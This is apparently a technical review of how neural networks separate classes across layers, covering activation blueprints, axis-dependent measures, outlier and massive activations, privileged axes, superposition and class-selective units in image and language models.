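For images they used two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNetV2, and read the layer just before the final classifier. They took 100 pictures each of cats, dogs and cars, and compared them by ordinary distances and by a measure based on what they call an activation blueprint. A class's blueprint is its average representation, rescaled so that the numbers add up to one:

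Q<sub>c</sub>(k) = z̄<sub>c</sub>(k) / Σ<sub>j</sub> z̄<sub>c</sub>(j).

Here z̄<sub>c</sub>(k) is the average activation of unit k over the reference pictures of class c. Rescaling a single picture's representation in the same way gives P<sub>x</sub>. The mismatch between picture and blueprint is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ<sub>k</sub> P<sub>x</sub>(k) ln( P<sub>x</sub>(k) / Q<sub>c</sub>(k) ),

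with a tiny constant added to Q<sub>c</sub>(k) to avoid division by zero. Suppose a layer has three units and the blueprint for "cat" is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). A picture with the pattern (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has a divergence of 0.04, and one with (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) has a divergence of 0.50. Doubling all of a picture's activations changes nothing, because only their proportions count.

Pictures matched the blueprint of their own class best. Cats and dogs had the most similar blueprints, and cats and cars the least similar. The team also tried two subjects that aren't ImageNet classes: electron microscopy and rangoli, a South Asian art of floor patterns. These pictures matched their own blueprints much less closely. The classifiers' answers were also more scattered. The five most common answers covered 37% to 63% of these pictures, compared with 89% to 99% for the ImageNet classes.

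Two further tests compared pictures within a class. Turkish roads deviated more from a blueprint of Indian roads than other Indian roads did, but standing cats matched a blueprint of sleeping cats about as well as other sleeping cats did. The Indian and Turkish pictures came from different collections, so differences in cameras and framing could account for some of the gap. The car pictures also came from a different collection than the cat and dog pictures, which may have made cars look more distinct.

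For language, Ponde and colleagues used BERT-large and OpenAI's decoder GPT-OSS-20B. They averaged the last layer's vectors over the tokens of each sentence, with 100 sentences per class. They chose three pairs of classes that they expected to be increasingly hard for people to tell apart. For each pair, they divided the cosine distance between the classes by the distance within them.

| Pair | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
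|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 |
| Hate speech and other tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 |

The researchers think separation declines steadily as the distinction becomes less clear, but only the last step supports this. In BERT, the two branches of computer science are slightly better separated than computer science and Shakespeare.

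They then checked whether the two classes vary in different ways even where their means nearly coincide. They reduced the vectors to 50 dimensions, computed a covariance matrix for each class, and divided the size of the difference between the matrices by their average size. This ratio was between 1.20 and 1.27 for the academic pairs, and 0.42 (GPT-OSS-20B) and 0.49 (BERT) for hate speech. In a test with shuffled labels, the p-values for hate speech were 0.025 and 0.130, so at most one model shows a difference. The p-values for the academic pairs were below 0.001, but they are harder to interpret because shuffling mixes the two topics, which adds the distance between their means to the variation within both shuffled groups. This makes the shuffled matrices larger and more alike, so the p-value can be low even if both topics vary in the same way. Subtracting each class's mean before shuffling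 would fix this.

When the team placed an instruction to classify the text before each tweet, the distinction didn't return, and the covariance difference fell slightly in both models. But they averaged over the words of the tweet, while a decoder forms its answer at the position after the text. They also gave no solved examples, and Xiong and colleagues found that classes in the last layer can keep becoming more separable over hundreds of examples.

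### Why the study leaves the question open

Ponde and colleagues examined both language models only at the last layer, which is often past the layer where classes are best separated. They acknowledge that they may have missed structure in earlier layers, and hate speech might be much better separated in the middle layers of GPT-OSS-20B.

The measures also differ between images and text. Blueprints require non-negative activations, which the two image classifiers have but transformers do not. For the language models, the team instead compared 50-bin histograms of each coordinate's values in each class. With 100 sentences per class, a bin holds two sentences on average, so chance has a large effect. Divergences for ResNet-50 and GPT-OSS-20B are therefore not on the same scale.

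The three text pairs differ in more than how clear the distinction between their classes is. The hateful and non-hateful tweets both came from one collection about the 2020 US election, which the team chose so that topic and style wouldn't separate them. The academic pairs were not matched this way. Lines such as "Brevity is the soul of wit" differ from definitions of algorithms in subject, period, style and source. Some of the drop from 1.4 to 1.01 may therefore come from better matching and not from the ambiguity of hate speech. Dividing the same tweets by an unambiguous label, such as which candidate they mention, would test this.

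A distance ratio close to 1 also doesn't mean that a classifier would fail. Suppose the vectors all have about the same length, vary equally in D independent directions, and differ between classes along only one line. If R is the ratio of cosine distances, the best flat boundary then classifies a share

Φ( √( D(R − 1) / 2 ) )

of the samples correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For R = 1.012 this gives:

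| Independent directions | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 60% |
| 100 | 78% |
| 500 | 96% |
| 1,024 | 99% |

The more directions the vectors vary in, the less one useful direction affects the average distance. BERT-large has 1,024 coordinates, but these are correlated, so the lower rows are probably too optimistic for it. A ratio of 1.012 could also mean that there is no separation. If the average within a class included each sentence's zero distance to itself, even random labels would give a ratio of about 1.010 with 100 sentences per class. Fitting a probe to held-out tweets would answer the question more directly than either calculation. Ponde and colleagues say that a lack of separation doesn't make classification impossible, and they call their findings indicative.

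### How to make the comparison fair

A fair experiment would train four networks from scratch with the same architecture, say a transformer of 24 layers with vectors of 1,024 numbers. Two would learn from images and two from text. Within each pair, one would predict content labels and the other the next token. All four would use a decoder's attention, so that the label models and the next-token models combine information in the same way. The image and text vocabularies should be the same size, for example 4,096 patch codes and 4,096 word pieces.

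The test data could consist of 100 image classes and 100 text topics, with 300 independent samples of each and the same number of tokens per sample. Equal class counts keep the chance level the same. It is harder to match difficulty, because words such as "protein" may identify a topic at the input, whereas a single image patch reveals little about a species. The image classes and text topics should therefore have similar probe accuracy both at the input and at the output of the label-trained networks.

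The comparison should then use the same measures at each layer of all four networks, including at least held-out probe accuracy and neighbour agreement. Manifold capacity would be a useful third measure because researchers have applied it to both kinds of network, although *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes its use on language models as still at an early stage. That paper tracks capacity as a model reasons instead of across its layers, so the comparison should take measurements for every text at a fixed point, before the model generates anything.

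Pooling can change how steeply measured class separation rises or falls across layers. In Llama 3 8B, *What are They Thinking?* (2026) found that probes for the concept of ambition did better on the average of all token vectors than on a single token's vector in most layers, but the gap narrowed with depth. The experiment should report results for both the average and the last position in all four networks. Repeating the measurements with shuffled labels and on untrained copies of the networks would show how much of each curve comes from chance and how much from the architecture.

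Networks of different depths can be compared by relative depth, the layer number divided by the total. The position of the peak is too unstable to be a good summary. A better one is the share of the gain that the network loses again by the end:

late loss = (peak − last layer) / (peak − input).

The fall in agreement after its peak, as a fraction of the rise before it, is about zero for ResNet-152 and about one half for ESM-2, where agreement rises from almost nothing to 80% and ends at 40%. Each of the four networks should be trained several times from different random starting points, because differences between single runs could be due to chance.

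| If the main cause is | The experiment should find |
|---|---|
| The training objective | Late loss for content classes in both next-token networks and in neither label-trained one |
| The data | Late loss in both text networks and in neither image network |
| The match between target and measured class | Late loss for content but not for next tokens in the next-token networks |
| The architecture | Similar curves in all four, which change when another design replaces the transformer |

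The first and third rows can both be true, and existing results make this the most likely outcome. The network trained on text with topic labels would be the most informative of the four, because nearly all the evidence on text comes from models that first learned to predict words. If its topics separated best at the last layer, as ImageNet classes do in a vision transformer, text itself could hardly be why language models peak earlier.

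## What a geometric measure implies about one unit

Good class separation in a layer implies very little about any single unit, because rotating the axes changes the units but not the distances. In the network's own axes, the distances can still be related to single units, but in language models a few coordinates can account for most of the distance.

### Rotating the axes

A rotation multiplies every representation x by a matrix Q whose transpose undoes it, so QᵀQ is the identity matrix. For any two samples x and y,

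‖Qx − Qy‖² = (x − y)ᵀQᵀQ(x − y) = ‖x − y‖².

No distance changes. But unit i now has the value

(Qx)<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> Q<sub>ij</sub> x<sub>j</sub>,

which in general is a mixture of all the old units.

Suppose a layer has 400 units and two equally common classes differ only in the first. That unit averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and every unit has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold at zero on the first unit fails only when the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction, so it classifies about 98% of samples correctly. A threshold on any of the other 399 units does no better than guessing.

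Rotating the layer can spread the difference evenly over all 400 units. The class centres are still 2 apart, but each unit gets only 1/√400, or a twentieth, of the difference, so its class averages are +0.05 and −0.05. Its noise still has a standard deviation of 0.5, because the noise is equally large in every direction. One unit alone now has an accuracy of Φ(0.1), or 54%. Adding up all 400 units gives averages of +20 and −20 with a standard deviation of 10, which restores the original 98%.

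| Units added up after the rotation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 25 | 69% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 400 | 98% |

An experimenter who knows only the distances can't tell these two layers apart. This is true even under complete neural collapse, which fixes the lengths of the class means and the angles between them but not their orientation relative to the units.

### Which measures ignore the axes

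The table lists what three kinds of change do to the measures defined earlier. Rescaling means multiplying each unit by its own positive number.

| Measure | Rotation | Rescaling each unit | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ratio, silhouette, neighbour agreement, class-mean margin | Unchanged | Can change | Can change |
| Separation fuzziness | Unchanged | Can change | Can change |
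| Scatter measure that inverts S<sub>W</sub> | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Manifold capacity, few-shot signal-to-noise ratio | Unchanged | Can change | Can change |
| Linear separability, with no penalty on the weights | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Probe that penalises large weights | Unchanged | Can change | Can change |
| GDV | Can change | Unchanged | Can change |

Any invertible linear map A preserves linear separability because the boundary can be transformed along with the data. If w · x + c separates the original samples, the weights (A<sup>−1</sup>)ᵀw with the same c give every transformed sample Ax the same score. A penalty on large weights breaks this invariance because the new weights may be much larger than w, although a rotation leaves their length unchanged.

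The GDV depends on the axes because it standardises each unit. Schilling and colleagues list shifting, rescaling and reordering the units as changes that don't affect it, but they don't list rotation. In the 400-unit example, the GDV is −0.0014 before the rotation and −0.0070 after it. Both values are tiny because nearly all the variation is noise, but the second is five times as strong. Before the rotation, the class difference gives the first unit a larger spread than the others, so standardising that unit shrinks the difference. After the rotation, no unit has an unusually large spread, so standardising leaves the difference almost unchanged. The GDV is stronger here when no single unit separates the classes, so it doesn't measure how selective the units are, even though it depends on the axes.

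### How much each unit contributes

A squared distance is a sum with one term per unit:

‖x − y‖² = Σ<sub>i</sub> (x<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>)².

For two classes A and B, the average squared distance between them minus the average squared distance within them is therefore also a sum over units:

Σ<sub>i</sub> (μ<sub>A,i</sub> − μ<sub>B,i</sub>)²,

where μ<sub>A,i</sub> is the average of unit i over class A. With the activations at hand, anyone can compute each unit's term in the network's own axes. In the example, the terms are one 4 and 399 zeros before the rotation, and 400 terms of 0.01 after it. The total is 4 both times.

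The total alone implies only that the largest single-unit term is at least as big as the average. Here, that means some unit has class averages at least 0.1 apart. With this much noise, that guarantees a unit with an accuracy of at least 54%, and the rotated layer shows that no higher accuracy can be guaranteed.

The distance ratio and the GDV both average plain distances, which don't split into one term per unit because the square root applies to the whole sum of squared differences. Cosine similarity does split this way, with the term u<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub> / (‖u‖‖v‖) for unit i.

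A unit can also be necessary for telling the classes apart even if its term is zero. In the two parallel diagonal lines of points used earlier, the first coordinate runs from 0 to 10 in both classes, so it contributes nothing to the distance between their means. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate gets at most 12 of the 22 points right. One that uses both coordinates can get all 22 right, because the boundary depends on how one coordinate compares with the other. The same can happen whenever two units vary together within a class.

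### Outlier coordinates

In language models, coordinates often contribute extremely unevenly to cosine similarity. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured each coordinate's share of the cosine similarity between 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. Their four transformers have 768 coordinates each, so an equal share would be 0.13%. The table also includes GloVe, an older method that represents each word with one fixed vector of 300 numbers.

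| Model and layer | Average similarity of random tokens | Share from the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% |
| RoBERTa, layer 7 | 0.71 | 73% |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% |

In XLNet's last layer, the dominant coordinate had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

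A large constant value raises every cosine similarity but cancels out of a Euclidean distance, so a coordinate distorts distances only if it varies. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also removed the most variable coordinates and checked how well the remaining distances predicted the original ones. After they removed three coordinates from layer 9 of GPT-2, the other 765 explained only 0.2% of the variation in distance. In layers 3 to 10, the figure never exceeded 26%. BERT was much less affected. Without its most variable coordinate, the rest still explained at least 92% of the variation in every layer except layers 10 and 11, where they explained 76% and 43%. (The published figures for removing five coordinates are identical to those for three in every transformer layer, so one of the two columns is probably a mistake.)

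A plain distance ratio in GPT-2's middle layers thus mostly compares samples on three coordinates, which respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. Classes could look well separated just because their samples contain different numbers of full stops. A real difference in the other coordinates would barely change the ratio.

Some of the apparent loss of meaning in late layers comes from this distortion. After Timkey and van Schijndel standardised the coordinates, similarities between word vectors matched human judgments about as well in the late layers as in the middle ones, or better. When they instead removed five coordinates, occurrences of the same word stayed more alike than random words in every layer. But the distortion can't fully explain the decline in separation by input word, because linear probes for the exact word form also get worse with depth, and a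 probe can give an outlier coordinate a small weight.

A coordinate that dominates the distances may have little effect on the model's output. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant coordinates barely changed the predicted words. *Representation Biases* describes a more general form of the problem. Networks represent some features more strongly than others because those features are simpler or more common in the data, so a feature's share of the variance is a poor guide to its importance.

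### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an even more concentrated effect. The paper defines a massive activation as a single value, at one coordinate of one token, that exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. For a short sentence in LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 values qualify. They lie in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. They appear abruptly at layer 2 and keep nearly the same values until layer 30.

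Sun and colleagues distinguish massive activations from outlier features, which are coordinates with large values at many tokens. By a common definition, LLaMA2-7B has 10 outlier features and LLaMA2-13B has 25, and none of them contains a massive activation. Timkey and van Schijndel's coordinates may be a mixture of both, because they are most strongly activated where massive activations occur.

In LLaMA2-7B, the two massive values at a token average 2,557 and −1,507. They contribute about 8.8 million to the squared distance between such a token and an ordinary one. If each of the other 4,094 coordinates differed by 1, they would add only 0.05% to that.

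The same problem affects whole texts after pooling. If only the first token has a massive activation of 2,557, averaging over tokens reduces it to 128 in a 20-token text and 102 in a 25-token text, so the texts differ by 26 in that coordinate because of their length. With last-token pooling in LLaMA2-7B, a one-sentence text may end on its first full stop, which carries massive activations, while a two-sentence text ends on its second, which doesn't. Leaving out the first token, or standardising within groups of texts with similar length and punctuation, would reduce these effects.

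*House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B has massive activations at the first full stop when the text begins with an ordinary token. When a start marker precedes the text, the massive activations move from the full stop to the marker. Two studies of the same sentences could therefore get different distances just because only one adds the marker.

Massive activations carry almost no information about content, since they hardly vary from text to text, yet the model depends on them. When Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. When they set them to their averages instead, accuracy didn't change. These activations draw attention to a few tokens, which then add nearly the same vector at every other position, like a constant term. Sun and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 with an explicit constant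 in its attention, and it performed equally well without developing massive activations.

*House of Cards* later found that these values first appear inside a feed-forward network in an early layer. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, report that a single coordinate of that network's input, at a fixed position in each model, controls them. When the coordinate's value is extreme enough in the right direction, the network's output approaches a quadratic function, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the output. This coordinate has a clear role, but that role is unrelated to separating classes.

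The values can also get much larger than in LLaMA2. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) cites a case where Gemma 3 activations exceeded 65,536, beyond the range of a common 16-bit number format, and caused numerical errors.

Comparisons with image networks need the same care. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in the later layers of two large vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2, at patches that vary from image to image. They found none in MAE, but one of its coordinates was large at every patch.

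### Why a network's own axes can be special

A network applies non-linear functions to each unit separately, so its axes aren't interchangeable in the way the rotation argument assumes. ReLU, for instance, turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating it back gives (1, −1). The next layer's weights could undo any rotation in a purely linear network, but they generally can't with a ReLU in between.

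Training might therefore favour particular axes, which researchers call privileged. The usual methods for comparing two networks can't detect this. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, point out that four of the most popular ones all ignore rotation. They propose pairing up individual units instead. Let r<sub>ij</sub> be the correlation, over the same set of inputs, between unit i of one network and unit j of another. Their score is

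s = max<sub>P</sub> Σ<sub>ij</sub> P<sub>ij</sub> r<sub>ij</sub>,

where P<sub>ij</sub> is the weight of each pair. All units within a network have the same total weight, but a unit may divide its weight among several partners, so the networks can differ in size. If they have the same number of units, s is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

Khosla and Williams trained convolutional networks from different random starting points and gradually rotated one network's representations. The score fell steadily as they rotated further, in both early and late layers. If the axes were arbitrary, further rotation should have made no difference on average. The score also fell in comparisons between two architectures, ResNet20 and VGG16, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

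This is good evidence that the axes of these networks aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the units represent classes. A unit could reappear in every network and still respond to something that has no name. Khosla and Williams note that most hidden units have no recognisable meaning.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extend the finding to brains in a conference abstract, *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They report that axes are consistent between individuals, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same kind of input. They also report advantages such as fewer active neurons and shorter wiring.

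A second abstract reports a test of whether the axes help with the task. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10, rewarding some for matching the units of a reference network and others for avoiding a match. The networks that matched were more accurate whichever layer was used, and the gap was wider for deeper layers. However, the matching score also depends on the information in the layer as a whole, so copying a network that already solves the task should improve accuracy whatever the axes are, and avoiding a match should reduce it. A fairer control would reward networks for matching a randomly rotated version of the reference, which has the same geometry but different axes.

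*Contravariance Theory* (2026) goes further and argues that sufficiently hard tasks force networks to share their axes. If so, high performance on such a task would imply something about single units. This would be consistent with the rotation argument, because the conclusion would depend on the task and the non-linear functions as well as the geometry. However, the theory concerns minimal solutions, and most trained networks have far more units than a minimal solution needs.

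In a transformer, the argument from non-linear functions covers feed-forward neurons but not residual-stream coordinates.

### More features than units

Even with privileged axes, a layer can't have a separate unit for each feature if it has more features than units. Three features in a layer of two units could have directions 120 degrees apart, but no rotation of the two axes lines up with all three. Researchers call representing more features than units superposition. It becomes easier in larger layers, because random directions there are nearly perpendicular. With 768 coordinates, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.04 in magnitude, so a layer can hold many more than 768 features with little overlap between any two.

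The overlap still causes interference, which non-linear functions can suppress. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, imagine one unit that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later unit can detect cars by computing

ReLU(a + b − 1.5),

where a and b are the activations of the two units (the numbers here are only for illustration). A car wheel sets both to 1, and the result is 0.5. A clock face sets only a to 1, and the result is 0. But a picture with both a cat and a dog also gives 0.5, and the network sees a car. Superposition therefore works best when most features are absent from most inputs.

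Some units have several unrelated meanings. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite one in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 that responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another that responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. They explain such units by a change of axes, which can occur even when there are enough units for every feature. If that were the whole explanation, some other set of axes would give each feature its own direction at right angles to the rest, but no such set exists under superposition.

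The number of classes doesn't show which explanation is right for ResNet-50, which has 2,048 pooled channels for 1,000 classes but may represent many more features than classes. When the classes are next words, the vocabulary is far larger than the number of coordinates, so most coordinates must help to distinguish many different words.

It is also hard to summarise how a unit with several meanings contributes to class separation. The lipstick-and-boar unit adds to the distance between each of its two classes and most other classes. If it responds equally strongly to both, it adds nothing to the distance between lipstick and boars.

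## Evidence on class-selective units

In an image classifier, both class separation and the share of units that respond mainly to one class grow with depth. But networks trained to avoid such units classify almost as well, so class separation doesn't require them. The evidence from language models is newer and is based on other definitions of selectivity.

### The class selectivity index

The usual index for image networks comes from Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, who adapted it from neuroscience. For one unit, compute the average activation for every class. With μ<sub>max</sub> the highest of these averages and μ<sub>rest</sub> the average over all the other classes,

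selectivity = (μ<sub>max</sub> − μ<sub>rest</sub>) / (μ<sub>max</sub> + μ<sub>rest</sub>).

If a channel's mean activation is 6 for goldfinches and 2 for the other classes, its selectivity index is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. It requires non-negative activations, which a ReLU guarantees but the residual stream of a transformer does not.

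A unit with a high value can respond to more than one class. With 1,000 classes, a channel that responds equally to lipstick and wild boars and to nothing else has a selectivity of 0.998, because its response is zero for 998 of the other 999 classes, which makes their average almost zero. An informative unit can also have a low value. Adding 100 to every activation of the goldfinch channel would lower its selectivity from 0.5 to 0.02 without changing any distance between samples.

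Chance also raises the index. For example, a channel's activations might be unrelated to class and have a standard deviation equal to their mean. With 1,000 classes of 50 photographs each, the highest class average would typically be about 50% above the others, which gives a selectivity of about 0.2. Shuffling the labels would show each unit's baseline.

### Selective channels by depth

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, counted selective channels in VGG-M, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers. Their index uses only the 100 images that activate a channel most. If these images come from M classes,

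selectivity = (100 − M) / 99.

A hundred random images would come from about 95 of the 1,000 classes, so the chance level is about 0.05. The first two layers had almost no selective channels. In the third layer, about 5% of channels were quite selective, and in the fifth, more than half scored above 0.6. A channel that scores 0.6 can still respond to about 40 classes, so many of these channels probably respond to a feature that related classes share, such as a dog's face. The share of colour-selective channels fell from 40% in the first layer to about 20% in the deeper ones.

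Morcos and colleagues also found that selectivity increased with depth in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They note that this agrees with Alain and Bengio's finding that probes do better in deeper layers. But the agreement is only between whole layers, and two quantities that both rise with depth may not be closely related.

### Removing units

A unit's selectivity poorly predicts how much the network's overall performance depends on it. Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the test loss rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to raise the loss less. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers the two were unrelated. In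 a ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing others.

The team suggests that highly selective units may even harm a network. Some support comes from batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activations during training. It made networks more robust to the removal of channels and made the channels less selective, although each channel carried more information about the classes overall.

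Average accuracy over all classes can hide large losses in a few of them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the removals in AlexNet and ResNet18 and looked at each class separately. One channel in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers the overall figure by 0.06 points. For more than half of the channels in that network's last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class.

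The largest accuracy drop among 365 classes will look bad after almost any disturbance, so these figures need a baseline. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random, removed one of the new directions, and rotated back. Removing a channel did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing a random direction, though the two differed very little in their effect on overall accuracy. This is good evidence that these networks use individual channels to distinguish particular classes. Such a role can't be detected from distances alone, because rotation preserves them.

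Removing a more selective channel did less damage overall but more damage to the worst-hit class, so the two teams' results are compatible. How much a network concentrates class information in single channels also depends on training. When Zhou and colleagues randomly switched off half the channels of the last convolutional layer during training, removing any one of them later did much less damage to its worst-hit class, though the network's overall accuracy was 2% lower.

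### Training networks without selective units

Removing a unit can't show whether the network needed to learn it. Several channels may carry the same information, so the loss of one changes little. The rest of the network has also adapted to a channel that suddenly disappears. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, avoided both problems by adding selectivity to the training loss:

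loss = cross-entropy − α · (average selectivity).

The average is taken over the channels of each convolutional layer and then over the layers. Training discourages selective channels when α is negative and encourages them when α is positive.

| Network and data | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold, from 0.35 to 0.22 | +2 |
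| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold, to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20-fold, nearly to zero | About −2 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | −0.5 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | About −1 |

The improvement in ResNet18 may not be specific to selectivity, since many kinds of penalty reduce overfitting. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value of α tested, and at α = 5 ResNet18's accuracy fell from 52% to about 25%.

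The ResNet20 result is the clearest evidence that classes can be well separated without selective units. The network lost only two points of accuracy, so the layers before the final classifier must still separate the classes almost as well. However, the near-zero selectivity is an average over layers, so the last convolutional layer may have kept more selectivity than the others.

A network could satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from individual channels to combinations of channels, so Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the linear combination with the highest selectivity. This maximum generally fell as the penalty increased, so the selectivity hadn't simply moved to combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, the maximum stayed about the same, so if individual channels became less selective there, some of the selectivity did move to combinations.

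Adding a constant to every activation could also lower the index without changing the geometry, but two further checks make this unlikely to be the full explanation. First, a different measure of selectivity also fell. Second, the team compared the networks using canonical correlation analysis, which is unaffected by constants and invertible linear maps. Networks trained with the penalty differed more from ordinary networks than from one another, so the penalty had changed more than the axes and offsets.

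### The first epoch of training

Networks learn many class-selective units even though they appear able to do without them. To find out why, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the training data (*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, 2023). Selectivity rose sharply in all four stages of the network during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs, it fell in the first three stages but stayed high in the last.

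The team then applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the first three stages, with α = −20. Starting the penalty at epoch 0 reduced accuracy for the rest of training, but starting it at any epoch from 1 to 5 reduced accuracy only slightly. If the team switched the penalty off after the first few epochs, the network took more than 20 epochs to recover.

This qualifies the earlier result but does not overturn it. At α = −1, where Leavitt and Morcos had found little or no harm, the penalty made hardly any difference even when applied from epoch 0. They had also found that much stronger penalties harmed their networks. Ranadive and colleagues show that a strong penalty can be nearly harmless if it starts late, so much of the harm may come from the first epoch. Selective channels in the earlier stages matter little to a trained network, but they may help early in training.

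Their explanation is that a network is nearly linear at the start of training, so later layers can directly reuse crude class-selective features from early ones. Representations in early and late stages were indeed much more alike during the first epochs. But a simpler explanation is that early training may be sensitive to any strong disturbance, which fits the finding that encouraging selectivity in the first four epochs also hurt accuracy. Applying an equally strong penalty to another property, such as average activation, would help decide between the two explanations.

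Ranadive and colleagues also removed channels at different points in training, starting with the most selective. In the network's first and third stages, this did more damage in early epochs than in later ones. But in every stage except the last, removing random channels did more damage throughout training than removing selective ones. One reason may be that an unselective channel can be active for every class, so setting it to zero changes the network's response to more images.

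### Neurons that recur across models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (June 2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared feed-forward neurons in separately trained models. They ran the same roughly ten million tokens through two language models and correlated the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other. Two neurons count as "Rosetta neurons" if they are each other's best match.

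The comparisons covered models from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters in the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as

R = c · N<sup>a</sup>,

where N is the total number of neurons, c is a constant and a is between 0.5 and 0.7. With ten times as many neurons, a model would therefore have three to five times as many Rosetta neurons, but their share of the total would fall to between a third and a half of what it was. Untrained models had few matches and no such trend, so the pattern depends on training.

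Rosetta neurons also became more selective in larger models. The measure here isn't the class selectivity index. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, in proportion to its activation. The team computed the cosine similarity s between this vector and the output vector of every token in the vocabulary, then took the excess kurtosis:

K = average of (s − s̄)⁴ / σ⁴ − 3,

where s̄ is the mean of the similarities and σ is their standard deviation. K is zero for a bell curve and large if a few tokens stand out from the rest. In Pythia, the average rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed near zero for the others. This measure describes which words a neuron makes more likely, and not which inputs activate it. It is therefore closer to selectivity for predicted-word classes than for topics or for the word just read.

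The team found a similar divergence in vision models. They used GPT-5.4 to check whether the 20 images that most activated a neuron shared a single visual feature. In larger OpenCLIP models, more of the Rosetta neurons met this test and fewer of the others did.

Part of the increase could come from the shrinking share of Rosetta neurons. If matching favours selective neurons, keeping a smaller fraction would raise the average selectivity of those kept, even if the population had not changed. Comparing a fixed fraction at every model size, such as the best-matched 1% of neurons, would remove this effect.

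Dravid and colleagues attribute the pattern to models' limited capacity to keep features apart. As models grow, more of the important features get their own neurons, but the number of less important features in superposition grows even faster. Their explanation predicts both the falling share and the growing difference in selectivity. But it assumes that the importance of features follows a power law, so the power law in the number of Rosetta neurons partly follows from that assumption.

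### Two concepts or one word

A neuron that responds to the word "bank" may appear to combine two concepts, lenders and riversides. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, April 2026) calls this a lexical confound and reports a test on 407 ambiguous words in nine transformers with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. The test compared feed-forward activations for four kinds of sentence pair: the same word in the same sense, the same word in different senses, different words with the same sense, and unrelated words.

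Two uses of a word in different senses activated more similar sets of neurons than two synonyms did, in all nine models. To measure the size of this effect, Ait Hou and Hwa divide it by the full range of similarity:

R<sub>lex</sub> = (same word, different sense − synonyms) / (same word, same sense − unrelated words).

The ratio fell from 0.74 to 0.29 through the layers of GPT-2, which fits the evidence that deeper layers hold less information about which word was the input.

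The paper argues that the effect isn't simply inherited from the input embeddings, where the ratio ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 across models. By the paper's own criterion, the ratio in later layers would have to be higher than in the embeddings to show this. The averages for GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-70B clearly aren't, so much of the effect may well be inherited.

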